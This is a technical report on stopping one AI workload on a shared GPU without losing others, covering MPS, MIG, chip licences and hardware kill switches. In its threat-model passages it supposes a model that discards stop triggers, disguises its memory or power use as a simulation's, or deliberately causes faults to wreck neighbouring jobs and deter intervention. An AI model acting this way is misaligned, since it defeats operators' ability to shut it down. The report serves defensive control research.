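# Selective shutdown of AI workloads on shared GPUs

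## How jobs share a GPU, and what it means to stop one

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Data centres use GPUs to train and run AI models, and also for fluid simulation, molecular modelling, rendering and data analysis. A single job often leaves part of a GPU's capacity unused, so operators have reason to place several jobs on the same device. *Breaking the Tradeoff*, by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, reports that GPU utilisation at major data centres is typically under 30% for computation and under 60% for memory.

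Selective shutdown means stopping or crippling one chosen workload on a shared GPU while the others continue. It has come up in AI safety because some proposals for controlling a dangerous model rely on a switch that disables the whole chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that such a switch also disables non-AI work and creates a single point of failure.

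### A model server beside a fluid simulation

Suppose an operator has two jobs running on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. One is a language model with 8 billion parameters that answers requests from several customers' accounts. The operator also runs copies of this model on other GPUs. The other job is a fluid simulation that an engineering team started two days ago. The operator now has reason to think the language model is doing harm, and wants to stop it without losing the simulation.

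Both kinds of program run on shared GPUs. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the fluid solver NekRS and the language model Llama 3 on an H100 with 96 GB of memory. Running alone, NekRS occupied only about 12% of the GPU's capacity for active threads, because the GPU had to wait for slower work on the ordinary processor (the CPU). Seven copies of NekRS sharing the GPU completed their work 2.4 times as fast as seven copies run one after another. That speedup is a reason to share a GPU, but the researchers never ran the solver beside the language model, so they did not measure how the two jobs would interfere with each other.

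Liu and colleagues ran a mixed pair of jobs, Llama 3.1 8B and an image generator, on the older A100. Under NVIDIA's default scheduling, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token of a reply grew 10.4-fold. Jobs on a shared GPU can slow each other badly even when nobody is stopping one, and stopping the model might well speed up the simulation.

The example applies less well to large jobs. *Flex-MIG* (2025), a system for running jobs across GPU partitions, excludes jobs that fill a whole GPU or need several, such as large language models. A model spread over many GPUs leaves little room for other jobs. Still, some sizeable models need only part of a GPU. Liu and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B at about 65 GB, little more than a third of the 180 GB on NVIDIA's B200.

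### Cores, memory and kernels

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a GPU as a collection of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are its cores. The H100 in the example has 132. Each core has its own small, fast memory. NVIDIA calls part of it shared memory because a group of threads on that core can use it to exchange data. All the cores use one larger L2 cache, which sits between them and the main memory, or DRAM. The DRAM holds the model's weights and the simulation's grid.

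A GPU relies on a process on the host (the CPU and its memory) to start its work. The process copies data to the GPU and launches a kernel, a program that the GPU runs as one unit of work. The GPU divides the kernel's threads into blocks and gives each block to one core, where it usually runs to completion. Many kernels finish within 100 microseconds, according to Liu and colleagues, and the process places its launches in a queue that the GPU hardware reads directly. The operating system therefore has no natural point at which to refuse a single kernel. If the process stops launching kernels, those already in the queue still run.

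Processes can share an NVIDIA GPU in three ways. The default, time-slicing, gives each process the whole GPU for a short turn, and kernels from different processes never run at the same time. Between turns, the hardware saves the state of one process and restores that of the next, which takes tens of microseconds.

The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several processes run at the same time, on different cores or on the same core. The processes have separate address spaces, but they compete for the L2 cache and memory bandwidth. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that a fatal fault in one process can end every other process running with it.

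Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides NVIDIA hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, part of the L2 cache and path to DRAM. A fault in one partition does not reach the others. On the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues used, the operator could give the server and the simulation 60 cores and 46.5 GiB each, leaving 12 cores that neither could use.

Even with MIG, jobs share the GPU's power limit and its PCIe link to the host. When Schieffer and colleagues ran a copy of a language-model training job in each of seven partitions, the copies together exceeded the chip's 700-watt limit and the GPU lowered its clock speed. One copy alone had stayed below the limit. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that a job that moves a lot of data over the PCIe link can delay its neighbours.

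An operator also has to set up the partitions in advance. The same work describes splitting one partition while another stays as it is, but only if the one being split is idle. Liu and colleagues say that resizing requires resetting the GPU, which ends every application on it. On either account, an operator whose server and simulation are already running together cannot put them in separate partitions without interrupting at least one.

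### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and saves intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the KV cache. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, and the GPU rereads the cache and the model's weights for every new token.

What limits the speed of each phase depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations the GPU performs per byte that it fetches from DRAM. The usual approximation, the roofline model, is:

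attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch 2.0 trillion bytes a second, so its cores wait for data whenever a workload performs fewer than 156 operations per byte fetched. Decode for a single request performs only about one, because the GPU uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of one to two. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB, and an A100 needs about 8 milliseconds to read them for each token, however fast its cores are. Servers reduce this problem by batching many requests together, so that one fetch of a weight serves all of them.

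Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured the difference on A100s. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, intensity fell from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. By the formula, the attainable speed falls from roughly 61% of the chip's peak to 5%. The prefill figure is still below 156, so memory matters there too. But they also recorded why the cores stalled, and only 24% of the stalls in prefill's matrix multiplications came from waiting for memory. Most of the rest came from arithmetic units that were busy or had not yet delivered a result. It is fair to say that computation mostly limits prefill and memory mostly limits decode.

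Which phase takes longer depends on the request. For replies of 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, decode took longer than prefill unless the prompt exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A mechanism that slows only one phase would therefore affect a chatbot and a document summariser differently.

Many fluid simulations are also limited by memory bandwidth. A common example is the lattice Boltzmann method, which models a fluid as populations of particles moving between the cells of a grid. *GPU-based compressible lattice Boltzmann simulations on non-uniform grids using standard C++ parallelism* (2025) reports that memory bandwidth is the main limit for weakly compressible flows, while computation matters more for fully compressible ones. *Multi-GPU Acceleration of PALABOS Fluid Solver using C++ Standard Parallelism* (2025) estimates the solver's peak speed from the GPU's bandwidth. If the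 engineering team's simulation is memory-bound, cutting bandwidth across the whole chip would slow it along with decode.

### Levels at which an operator can stop something

"Stopping the model" can mean anything from cutting off one reply to closing a building. The table sets out the levels for the example.

| Level | What the operator stops | What else stops with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One prompt and its reply | Nothing; the server continues with the rest of its batch |
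| Account | Everything one customer sends | That customer's harmless requests |
| Model | Every copy of the model, on every GPU | All customers' use of that model |
| Process | The server on this GPU | The replies it is producing for all customers; the simulation too, if the stop causes a fault under MPS |
| Partition | Everything in one MIG partition | Any other job in that partition; the simulation survives in a partition of its own |
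| Chip | The whole GPU | The simulation |
| Site | Every GPU in the data centre | Every job in the building |

The levels do not always fit inside one another. A model is a larger target than a process because its copies run on many chips. Yet stopping every copy can leave the simulation running, while switching off this one chip ends the simulation but not the model's other copies. If the harm comes from the model itself rather than one customer's use of it, ending the server on this GPU only reduces the number of copies. Even a site shutdown does not stop copies at other sites.

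The narrow levels of shutdown also depend more on the server software. The GPU holds a queue of kernels and has no record of which customer wrote which prompt. Only the server can match kernels to prompts and customers, so the operator has to act through it to stop a single request or account.

### Deciding, finding and stopping

To shut down a dangerous workload, a person or an automated system has to decide that it is dangerous, find where it is running, and stop it. Discussions of shutdown tend to treat these three tasks as one. Ma and Forzani write that detection and enforcement "can be naturally decoupled". Their proposed mechanism for slowing AI workloads would accept a trigger (the signal that activates it) from any detector, provided that the signal's path is as well protected as the mechanism itself.

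Dividing the engineering work this way is sensible, but the tasks still affect each other's results. The least precise task determines the collateral loss, meaning the work lost or slowed in jobs that were not the target. For example, a power meter might show that some AI workload on the GPU is behaving suspiciously, but not which process it belongs to. Even with an excellent tool for ending single processes, the operator may then have no better choice than to switch off the chip.

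Ordinary tools can mislead an operator who is trying to find a workload. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that monitoring software attributes everything MPS client processes do to the MPS server process. In the example, an operator who looked up the source of the load would find one entry for the model and the simulation together. Containers, which package a program with its own view of the system, can also cause confusion. A process can have the number 6 inside its container and 1024 on the host, and a command that uses the wrong number will miss the intended process.

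### Ending, suspending and throttling

Ending a job destroys its working state. The server loses its KV cache and every unfinished reply, though it can reload the weights from storage. The damage to the simulation would be greater, because it would lose everything it had computed since its last saved checkpoint.

Suspending a job halts it but keeps its state. This suits an operator who is unsure whether to stop the job, because a false alarm then delays the work instead of losing two days of results. The hardware already has the basic ability, since time-slicing suspends each process when its turn ends. But a suspended server still holds its 16 GB or more of GPU memory unless something moves the data elsewhere, and anyone with sufficient control of the machine can resume the job as long as its state exists.

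Throttling slows a job without stopping it, by limiting a resource the job needs. This allows a response proportional to the evidence. But a model slowed to a fifth of its speed still finishes a ten-second reply in fifty seconds. If one short output is enough to cause the harm, throttling only delays it, and the delay is useful only if somebody investigates. Throttling is more useful when the harm depends on volume or speed, as with a model that attacks many computers at once.

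### The test for each mechanism

Four questions apply to every mechanism: what it stops, how fast it acts, what collateral loss it causes, and which software or hardware the operator must trust.

Shutdown speed should be measured from trigger to effect. Ma and Forzani expect that checking the cryptographic signature on an order would take far longer than the switching, and a human decision could take longer than both. Collateral loss should be measured against the simulation's speed on the shared GPU before the intervention. A comparison with its speed on a GPU of its own would also count the slowdown that sharing normally causes.

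Trust matters most when the model may be the adversary. Ma and Forzani assume a model that can execute code on the host, modify its own kernels and interact with the operating system, but cannot alter the chip. Under that assumption, an operator cannot rely on a stop that depends on the server software, and a stop in the operating system or the GPU driver fails if the model gains control of those too. A hardware mechanism still works after such a takeover, but the operator must then trust whoever built the chip and whoever has the authority to trigger the stop, because a forged order would also stop the simulation.

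## Switching off the whole chip

An operator can already stop every job on a GPU by cutting its power. For the H100 that runs a model server beside a fluid simulation, this works immediately and needs no new hardware, but the simulation loses everything since its last checkpoint. It also requires somebody who has access to the machine and is willing to stop it. Designers of on-chip switches mostly have harder cases in mind, such as a smuggled chip whose owner refuses to cooperate, or a model that has taken control of the host.

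### How a chip checks an order

A chip that obeyed any stop message would let anyone end the simulation, so it has to authenticate each message by checking that the right authority sent it and that nobody has changed it. In a secret-key design, the chip and the authority hold the same key. The authority computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the chip recomputes the tag and compares the two. In a public-key design, the authority signs the message with a private key that it never shares, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who extracts the secret key from a chip can forge any message. The public-key design avoids this problem because the chip holds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign messages.

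Authentication does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. One defence is to number the messages. The chip stores the highest number it has accepted so far and applies this rule:

accept a message if its tag or signature is valid and its number > the stored number; then store the new number

The stored number must survive a loss of power, and an attacker must be unable to reset it. A chip without such memory can generate a random number, or nonce, and accept only a reply made for that nonce. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes 128-bit nonces. After 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

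The switch must also control something the chip cannot work without. Petrie's simplest example is a circuit that sends packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. If that circuit stops, any computation that depends on it fails, no matter which program launched it.

### Stop orders and expiring licences

A chip can be designed to run until it receives a stop order, or to run only while it holds a valid licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so can block a stop order. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the chip still stops when its current licence expires.

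If someone cuts the connection, a chip that waits for a stop order keeps running both the model and the engineering team's simulation, while a licensed chip stops both when its licence runs out. The licensed chip is safer if the danger is the model, but the engineering team, or a hospital whose scanner contains a GPU, is safer with a chip that keeps running.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware (the chip's built-in software). Each licence is numbered, applies to one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature, rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter. The meter falls as the chip runs, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another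 licence.

This makes the shutdown slow. Once the regulator decides to stop issuing licences, the delay is:

time until the chip stops = unused clock cycles ÷ clock cycles per second

Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a chip would run for 7.7 days after loading it. An owner who had stockpiled licences could continue for longer, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

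Shorter licences would stop the model sooner, but they would also leave less time to repair a broken connection. The embedded design has the same trade-off. For that design, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore the link or carry the messages by hand on a storage device, but would also let a dangerous model keep running for that long.

An operator with physical access can avoid the wait by cutting the power, which would stop the model immediately. In the embedded design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so nobody could restart the chip without a fresh licence. This requirement prevents a model that controls the host from undoing the shutdown, though it doesn't make the shutdown faster.

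Licensing does not remove the need for detection either. Regulators would probably automate most renewals for approved owners, as Petrie expects for the firmware scheme, so the chip running the dangerous model would keep receiving licences until somebody had a reason to refuse one.

### Thousands of small switches

Firmware is quick to deploy. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, and NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. But the scheme remains open to physical attacks, such as tampering with the meter's wiring so that it undercounts.

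The embedded design spreads the switch across the chip to make such attacks harder. It places thousands of security blocks among the computing circuits, each with its own nonce generator, signature checker and allowance. Each block controls a small but essential operation. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

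That cost is small, but nobody has built the design. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari puts embedded off-switches under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls of this kind, and another four years to get them widely used. The circuits in H100s already in data centres can't be changed, though their firmware could be updated.

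A security expert might doubt even that timetable. One interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) called it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to trade performance for security. The paper adds that fixing a weakness in an on-chip mechanism can delay the release of the whole chip.

### A stop order in 64 bytes

In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani (2026) builds a switch that acts on command. A trusted monitor outside the GPU determines when to intervene and sends a 64-byte trigger. The switch can then disable or throttle the GPU's computation.

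The trigger reaches the chip as data. A module on the chip monitors the bus that carries writes to main memory, at a point after the cache, and checks for the 64-byte trigger. The operating system and the model cannot detect this tap, and the module has no software interface for turning it off. The module authenticates each trigger with a secret key stored on the chip, using ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method that encrypts a message and attaches a tag that exposes any change. It also checks a counter to reject replays. A valid trigger toggles the GPU off or on, so the authority can turn it back on after a false alarm.

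Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 0.9 microseconds at 1.5 billion cycles a second. That is far less than the 100 microseconds within which many kernels finish. The figure excludes the time it takes the monitor to detect a problem and get the trigger into memory, and either step could take much longer. Ma and Forzani also require an authenticated trigger for their memory throttles, so such a module could in principle activate throttling, a gentler response than a shutdown.

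Delivering the trigger to the chip is the weak point, because a model that controls the host could try to discard the data carrying it before the GPU writes that data to memory. Forzani experiments with hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking data, but finds that analysis can detect the concealment.

Forzani wrote the module in RTL, code that describes a circuit precisely enough to simulate it before manufacture, and tested it with two open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both, the module accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and toggled correctly. This is good evidence that the logic works and does not depend on the details of one processor.

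The simulation provides less evidence about an H100. A commercial GPU spreads its memory traffic over many channels, so its designers would have to ensure that one tap captures the whole message, or combine the readings of several taps. They would also have to fit the module into the chip without slowing the circuits around it. The simulation covers only the logic, so it cannot show whether an attacker with laboratory equipment could extract the key or cut the wire that carries the module's output.

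Forzani puts the module's area at less than one part per million of a GPU die. This must refer to a large commercial chip, since a millionth of a very small design could not hold a cryptographic circuit. By transistor count, a millionth of an H100 is 80,000 transistors, enough for two of Petrie's security blocks. Petrie's design is thousands of times larger because it has to resist people who can physically alter the chip. A model that can only access software cannot do that, so one well-placed module may be enough against it.

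### What a blunt switch avoids

A whole-chip switch avoids the difficult engineering problem of identifying what the chip is running. For this reason, Petrie thinks the firmware scheme would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

Switching off the whole chip also gives a dangerous model fewer ways to evade shutdown. Under a selective mechanism, the model has a reason to imitate the simulation by changing how it uses memory or how much power it draws. Imitation is useless against a switch that stops the simulation too. Some evasion remains possible in the embedded design, where an attacker might rewrite a program to use only circuits that no security block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path. The manufacturer can do that once, before selling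 the chip, whereas a system that classifies workloads needs updating as new disguises appear.

A blunt switch is easiest to justify if the possible harm is much greater than two days of lost simulation.

### The work that stops with the model

Switching off the whole chip also stops every other job running on it. NVIDIA's hardware partitions don't prevent this, because up to seven customers' jobs would all depend on the same switch. The control flow in Petrie's two designs has no step that saves a job's state before the chip halts. In the embedded version, separate blocks could also run out of allowance at slightly different moments, so a simulation running on the chip might produce faulty results before it stopped.

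Because a licence belongs to a chip, stopping the model's copies on other GPUs would mean finding every chip that held a copy and refusing that chip's licence. Everything else running on those chips would stop too.

One way to soften a shutdown is to leave the chip some of its speed. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its computational performance when its licence expires. If everything slowed equally, a simulation with one day left would need 100 days, and a ten-second reply from the model would take almost 17 minutes.

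But the result depends on which resource the chip limits. If an A100 lost 99% of its arithmetic speed but kept its full memory bandwidth, its peak would fall to about 3.1 trillion operations a second, still more than the roughly 2 trillion that decode for a single request can use. By the roofline formula, decode would not slow down, while prefill would fall to under 2% of its former speed. Such a fallback could therefore still let a model generate text at full speed once it had processed the prompt.

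Petrie and colleagues suggest another way to limit the damage, which is to let the chip always run approved programs, even without a licence. An authority could sign certain programs as safe, including common non-AI simulations. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks all the instructions and data going in or out. In the example, the language model would stop and an approved version of the fluid solver would continue.

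This would turn the licence into a form of selective shutdown, but an engineering team that modified its solver would need a new signature. The permission is also irrevocable by design, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a loophole in such a rule would be hard to fix after chips had shipped. If a signed simulation program could run other code, a model might use it to stay active. Still, checking a program's cryptographic signature should be harder to fool than guessing its purpose from its behaviour. Petrie lists licences for specific models or approved workloads as future work on the embedded design.

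### Who holds the key

The harm from a stolen key depends on the kind of switch. With a stop-order switch like Forzani's, a thief could shut down other people's chips and, because the trigger is a toggle, turn a dangerous model back on. With a licence, the thief could keep chips running that the authority wanted to stop. The thief could not use the licence key to shut a chip down directly, but Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that relied on it.

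Petrie's precautions include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and hardware security modules, devices built to keep keys secret. However, a hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that whenever security researchers had obtained one of these modules, they had broken its guarantees.

The key poses a risk even in the hands of its legitimate holder. Ansari calls the power to disable chips remotely a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept, and therefore rates the idea as politically speculative even if engineers can make it work. Petrie and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who sets rules for the chips could easily exert great power over their owners.

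Both Petrie's designs and the joint proposal would let several parties share control. Suppose six regulators hold keys and a licence needs four signatures, the two-thirds share that Petrie gives as an example. A thief would have to steal four keys to forge a licence, but any three regulators could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If the same rule applied to stop orders, four regulators would have to agree before anything stopped, so any three could block an urgent shutdown. Sharing control makes it harder for one party to abuse it, but the designers still have to choose whether the chips stay on or shut down when the parties disagree.

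### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA rejects kill switches altogether, a position its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out in August 2025. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the company was under pressure from some American lawmakers, who wanted tracking technology in exported chips, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that its products already contained backdoors.

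NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a flaw in the switch could affect those systems as well as AI workloads. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can disable a system, and a kill switch would deliberately add such a weakness. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone, but not a control that the owner cannot remove.

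NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to protect communications while leaving the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and the government abandoned the programme after a public backlash. NVIDIA concludes that a control reserved for a trusted authority creates a central target and destroys users' confidence.

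The most direct published reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, defends location checks but agrees with NVIDIA that chips should not have kill switches. It supports an American bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. It says that the Clipper comparison fails because location checks need no new hardware, cannot read a customer's data and would operate openly under the companies' control.

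Those three replies apply less well to an off-switch. Petrie's firmware scheme needs no new hardware, but the embedded blocks and Forzani's module do. And the purpose of an off-switch is to take control away from the company that owns the chip. Only the point about data still applies, because Clipper gave the government access to the contents of messages, whereas a licence check needs only nonces and signatures. However, Petrie notes that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces could worry the operators of isolated data centres, who might suspect that other information was leaving too.

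NVIDIA's comparison is weaker where it treats a kill switch as a secret backdoor, because a manufacturer could publish the design of a licence system and let outsiders inspect it. Petrie and colleagues make this openness a condition of their system. Publishing the design would not solve the problem of the central key, however, so NVIDIA's objection holds there. Petrie's list of threats includes theft or destruction of the key and loss of the connection to the authority. An attacker who blocked licence renewals for long enough could stop scanners and simulations without breaking any cryptography.

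For now, American legislators have moved away from mandatory switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticised earlier versions of the bill that would have had officials assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch. By June 2026 the text had changed. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". The Action Fund overstates this change when it describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require them, but it does not ban a company from installing one either.

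NVIDIA's own products have also moved closer to remote supervision while staying within the company's stated limits. In September 2026 it presented Sentry, a security system that monitors AI agents independently. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Despite the headline, it does not disable the GPU. Two months later, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to prove where their data-centre GPUs were.

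There is little practical experience to test either side's predictions against. In a November 2026 newspaper column, *'Kill switch'*, Sharma found no widely documented case of a major chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation.

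## Ending one process on a shared NVIDIA GPU

An operator who can log in to the machine can stop the language model without switching off the H100. The model server is an ordinary process on the host, and Linux can end it with one command. Whether the fluid simulation keeps running depends mainly on how the two jobs share the GPU.

### From the kill command to the GPU

The `kill` command sends a signal to a process. The default signal, SIGTERM, is a request to exit, which a program can ignore or catch so that it can finish its work first. A program cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL, which the operator sends with `kill -9`. Linux then stops running the program's code and closes everything the process had open, including its connection to the NVIDIA driver.

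That ends the process on the host, but the GPU may still hold its work. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* describes the structures the driver must dismantle. A process's GPU state, including its memory allocations, belongs to a context. Within the context, the process submits work through streams, which are queues whose operations run in order. Each stream feeds a channel, from which the GPU reads commands. The driver collects channels into time-slice groups, and the GPU's scheduler gives each group a turn.

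To clean up after a dead process, the driver has to stop the GPU from reading the process's channels, so that queued kernels never start. NVIDIA's *XID Errors*, a catalogue of driver messages, has an entry called "Preemptive Channel Removal", which fits this step. The driver must also wait for running kernels to finish or interrupt them. It can then remove the context and free its memory. The exact sequence is hard to establish from outside NVIDIA, because much of the code that manages channels is closed firmware running on a small processor inside the GPU.

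The wait for a running kernel to finish is usually short, since many kernels finish within 100 microseconds. But a hostile or faulty program could launch a kernel that loops forever, and the driver would have to interrupt it.

Some GPU memory can stay allocated after a process ends, so a high memory reading doesn't prove that the server is still running. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, lets two processes map the same physical memory, which stays allocated until both have released it. On some systems, the operating system manages the GPU's memory instead of the driver. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line tool for managing GPUs, memory on those systems typically stays allocated after a process ends.

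### Time-slicing

Under time-slicing, the server and the simulation have separate contexts and time-slice groups, so the operator can end the server with an ordinary `kill`. Once the driver has cleared the server's last kernel off the cores and removed its group, the simulation gets the server's turns.

The separation also helps if the server crashes. A fatal fault is an error that a GPU program cannot continue after, such as an attempt to read an address outside its own memory. When one occurs, the driver removes every channel in the faulting program's time-slice group. It leaves the other groups intact and does not have to reset the GPU. But a fault in the device itself, such as overheating or an uncorrectable hardware error, makes the whole GPU unavailable until someone resets it.

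AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes time-slicing as sharing "without isolation". This is fair for memory and speed, because time-slicing reserves neither for any job. But time-slicing does isolate program faults, because the separate groups keep a fault in one from affecting the others.

### MPS

Under MPS, the language-model server and the simulation are clients of the MPS server, the program that manages the sharing, and they share one context. This makes an ordinary `kill` dangerous. According to NVIDIA's guide, ending a client with Ctrl-C or a signal while it has GPU work outstanding can leave the MPS server and the other clients in an undefined state. They may hang, fail unexpectedly or corrupt data, and the operator must then restart the MPS server and all its clients.

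Corruption could be worse for the engineering team than a crash. A simulation that crashes goes back to its last checkpoint, but one that continues with wrong numbers might produce a result that somebody uses.

There is little evidence about how often the problem NVIDIA warns about occurs. In *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, a user of NVIDIA's Thor chip reported that a crash in one process had left the MPS server with a lasting error. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the problem with the user's sample program.

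#### The safe command

The current documentation does include a command that ends one client safely. In version 3 of MPS, the operator first lists the clients:

`nvidia-cuda-mps-control client list --all`

This shows the process number and the command line of each client, so the operator can tell the language model from the simulation even though ordinary monitoring tools attribute both to the MPS server. The next command ends the chosen client's GPU work:

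`nvidia-cuda-mps-control client terminate <process number>`

The older version 2 has an equivalent, `terminate_client`, which also needs the process number of the MPS server. In both versions, the MPS server removes the client's contexts, even if they are active, and then reports success or an error. Once the contexts are removed, the language model's process receives an error when it tries to use the GPU. NVIDIA says the operation does not affect other clients.

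The process is still running on the host, with its files and network connections open, so the operator has to end it with `kill -9`, which is now safe. An operator who runs `kill -9` first takes the risk that the MPS command is meant to avoid.

NVIDIA does not say how long the command takes. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* provides a rough guide because it tests the same termination mechanism in a modified driver. The researchers caused faults in a client and measured how long the driver took to safely remove it. This took 98 to 183 milliseconds in tests with many faulting threads or repeated illegal accesses, and up to 1.04 seconds in tests with up to eight faulting clients. These times include handling the fault, so an ordinary termination may be quicker.

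The client may not stop at once. The researchers note that kernels on its other streams can keep running until the termination is complete. At the earlier estimate of 8 milliseconds a token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, 183 milliseconds would be enough for about 23 more tokens in each reply. That would rarely matter for a chatbot, but a program that was about to send a harmful command could still send it.

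#### Faults that spread

The safe command does not protect the simulation from a fault that occurs before the operator acts. The researchers found 14 kinds of fatal fault that a program can trigger, and 12 of them end every client on the GPU under MPS. The other two occur in the engine that copies data, where each client has its own time-slice group.

The cause is partly in the hardware. When a core encounters an illegal instruction, it reports the type of error but not the channel that the instruction came from. The driver cannot identify which client is at fault, so it removes the whole group, which under MPS also includes the simulation.

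A fatal fault can reach clients that share no GPU with the client that caused it. In NVIDIA's example, client A uses GPU 0, client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, client C uses GPU 1, and client D uses GPU 2. If A causes a fatal fault, it also reaches B and C, because B uses both GPUs, while D continues running. The MPS server then accepts no new clients on GPUs 0 and 1 until A, B and C have exited. NVIDIA leaves it to the clients to exit, so a client that did not exit would keep both GPUs unavailable to new clients until somebody killed it.

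A hostile model could exploit this. If it can modify its own kernels, as Ma and Forzani assume, it could deliberately run an illegal instruction and destroy the simulation, either to do damage or to make an operator reluctant to intervene.

One of two partial remedies is a change to the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver. The researchers added about 1,000 lines that redirect an illegal memory access to a dummy page and then end only the client responsible. In their test, a language model sharing the GPU with the faulty client showed no visible loss of speed. They cite a study of 2.1 million hours of H100 use in which such memory faults made up 94% of all faults, so the change would keep most accidental faults from ending other clients. It would do less against an adversary, who could cause a fault with an illegal instruction instead. The researchers could not isolate those faults because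 closed firmware handles them.

The other remedy is to give each client its own cores. NVIDIA's static partitioning divides an H100 into blocks of eight cores, so the operator could give the server and the simulation eight blocks each, leaving four of the 132 cores unused. According to the researchers, from version r610 the driver can use this division to trace a fault on a core to the client that owns it, which isolates some of the faults that would otherwise spread. However, neither job can use the other's idle cores. The operator also has to assign the partitions before the jobs start, so partitioning cannot protect a simulation that is already sharing cores with the model.

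### MIG

Under MIG, the operator can end the server with an ordinary `kill`, as under time-slicing, but the hardware protects the simulation better. NVIDIA (2020) states that one client cannot affect the work or scheduling of another. The partitions share a power limit and the PCIe link, so ending a job also leaves more power and PCIe bandwidth for the others.

The protection applies between GPU instances, the partitions that have their own memory. An operator can divide a GPU instance into compute instances, which have their own cores but share the GPU instance's memory and copy engines. If the server and the simulation are in different compute instances of the same GPU instance, the separation is weaker. If both are in a single compute instance, they share it by time-slicing or MPS, with the risks already described.

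After ending the server, the operator may also want to remove its partition so that nothing can start there. On the A100, this probably doesn't require resetting the whole GPU, although earlier accounts disagreed with each other about this. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* states that turning MIG on requires a reset, but afterwards an operator can create and destroy partitions while the GPU is in use. A partition must be idle before the operator can destroy it. NVIDIA's *Guest MIG Reconfiguration*, which covers virtual machines, adds that even a monitoring program counts as use.

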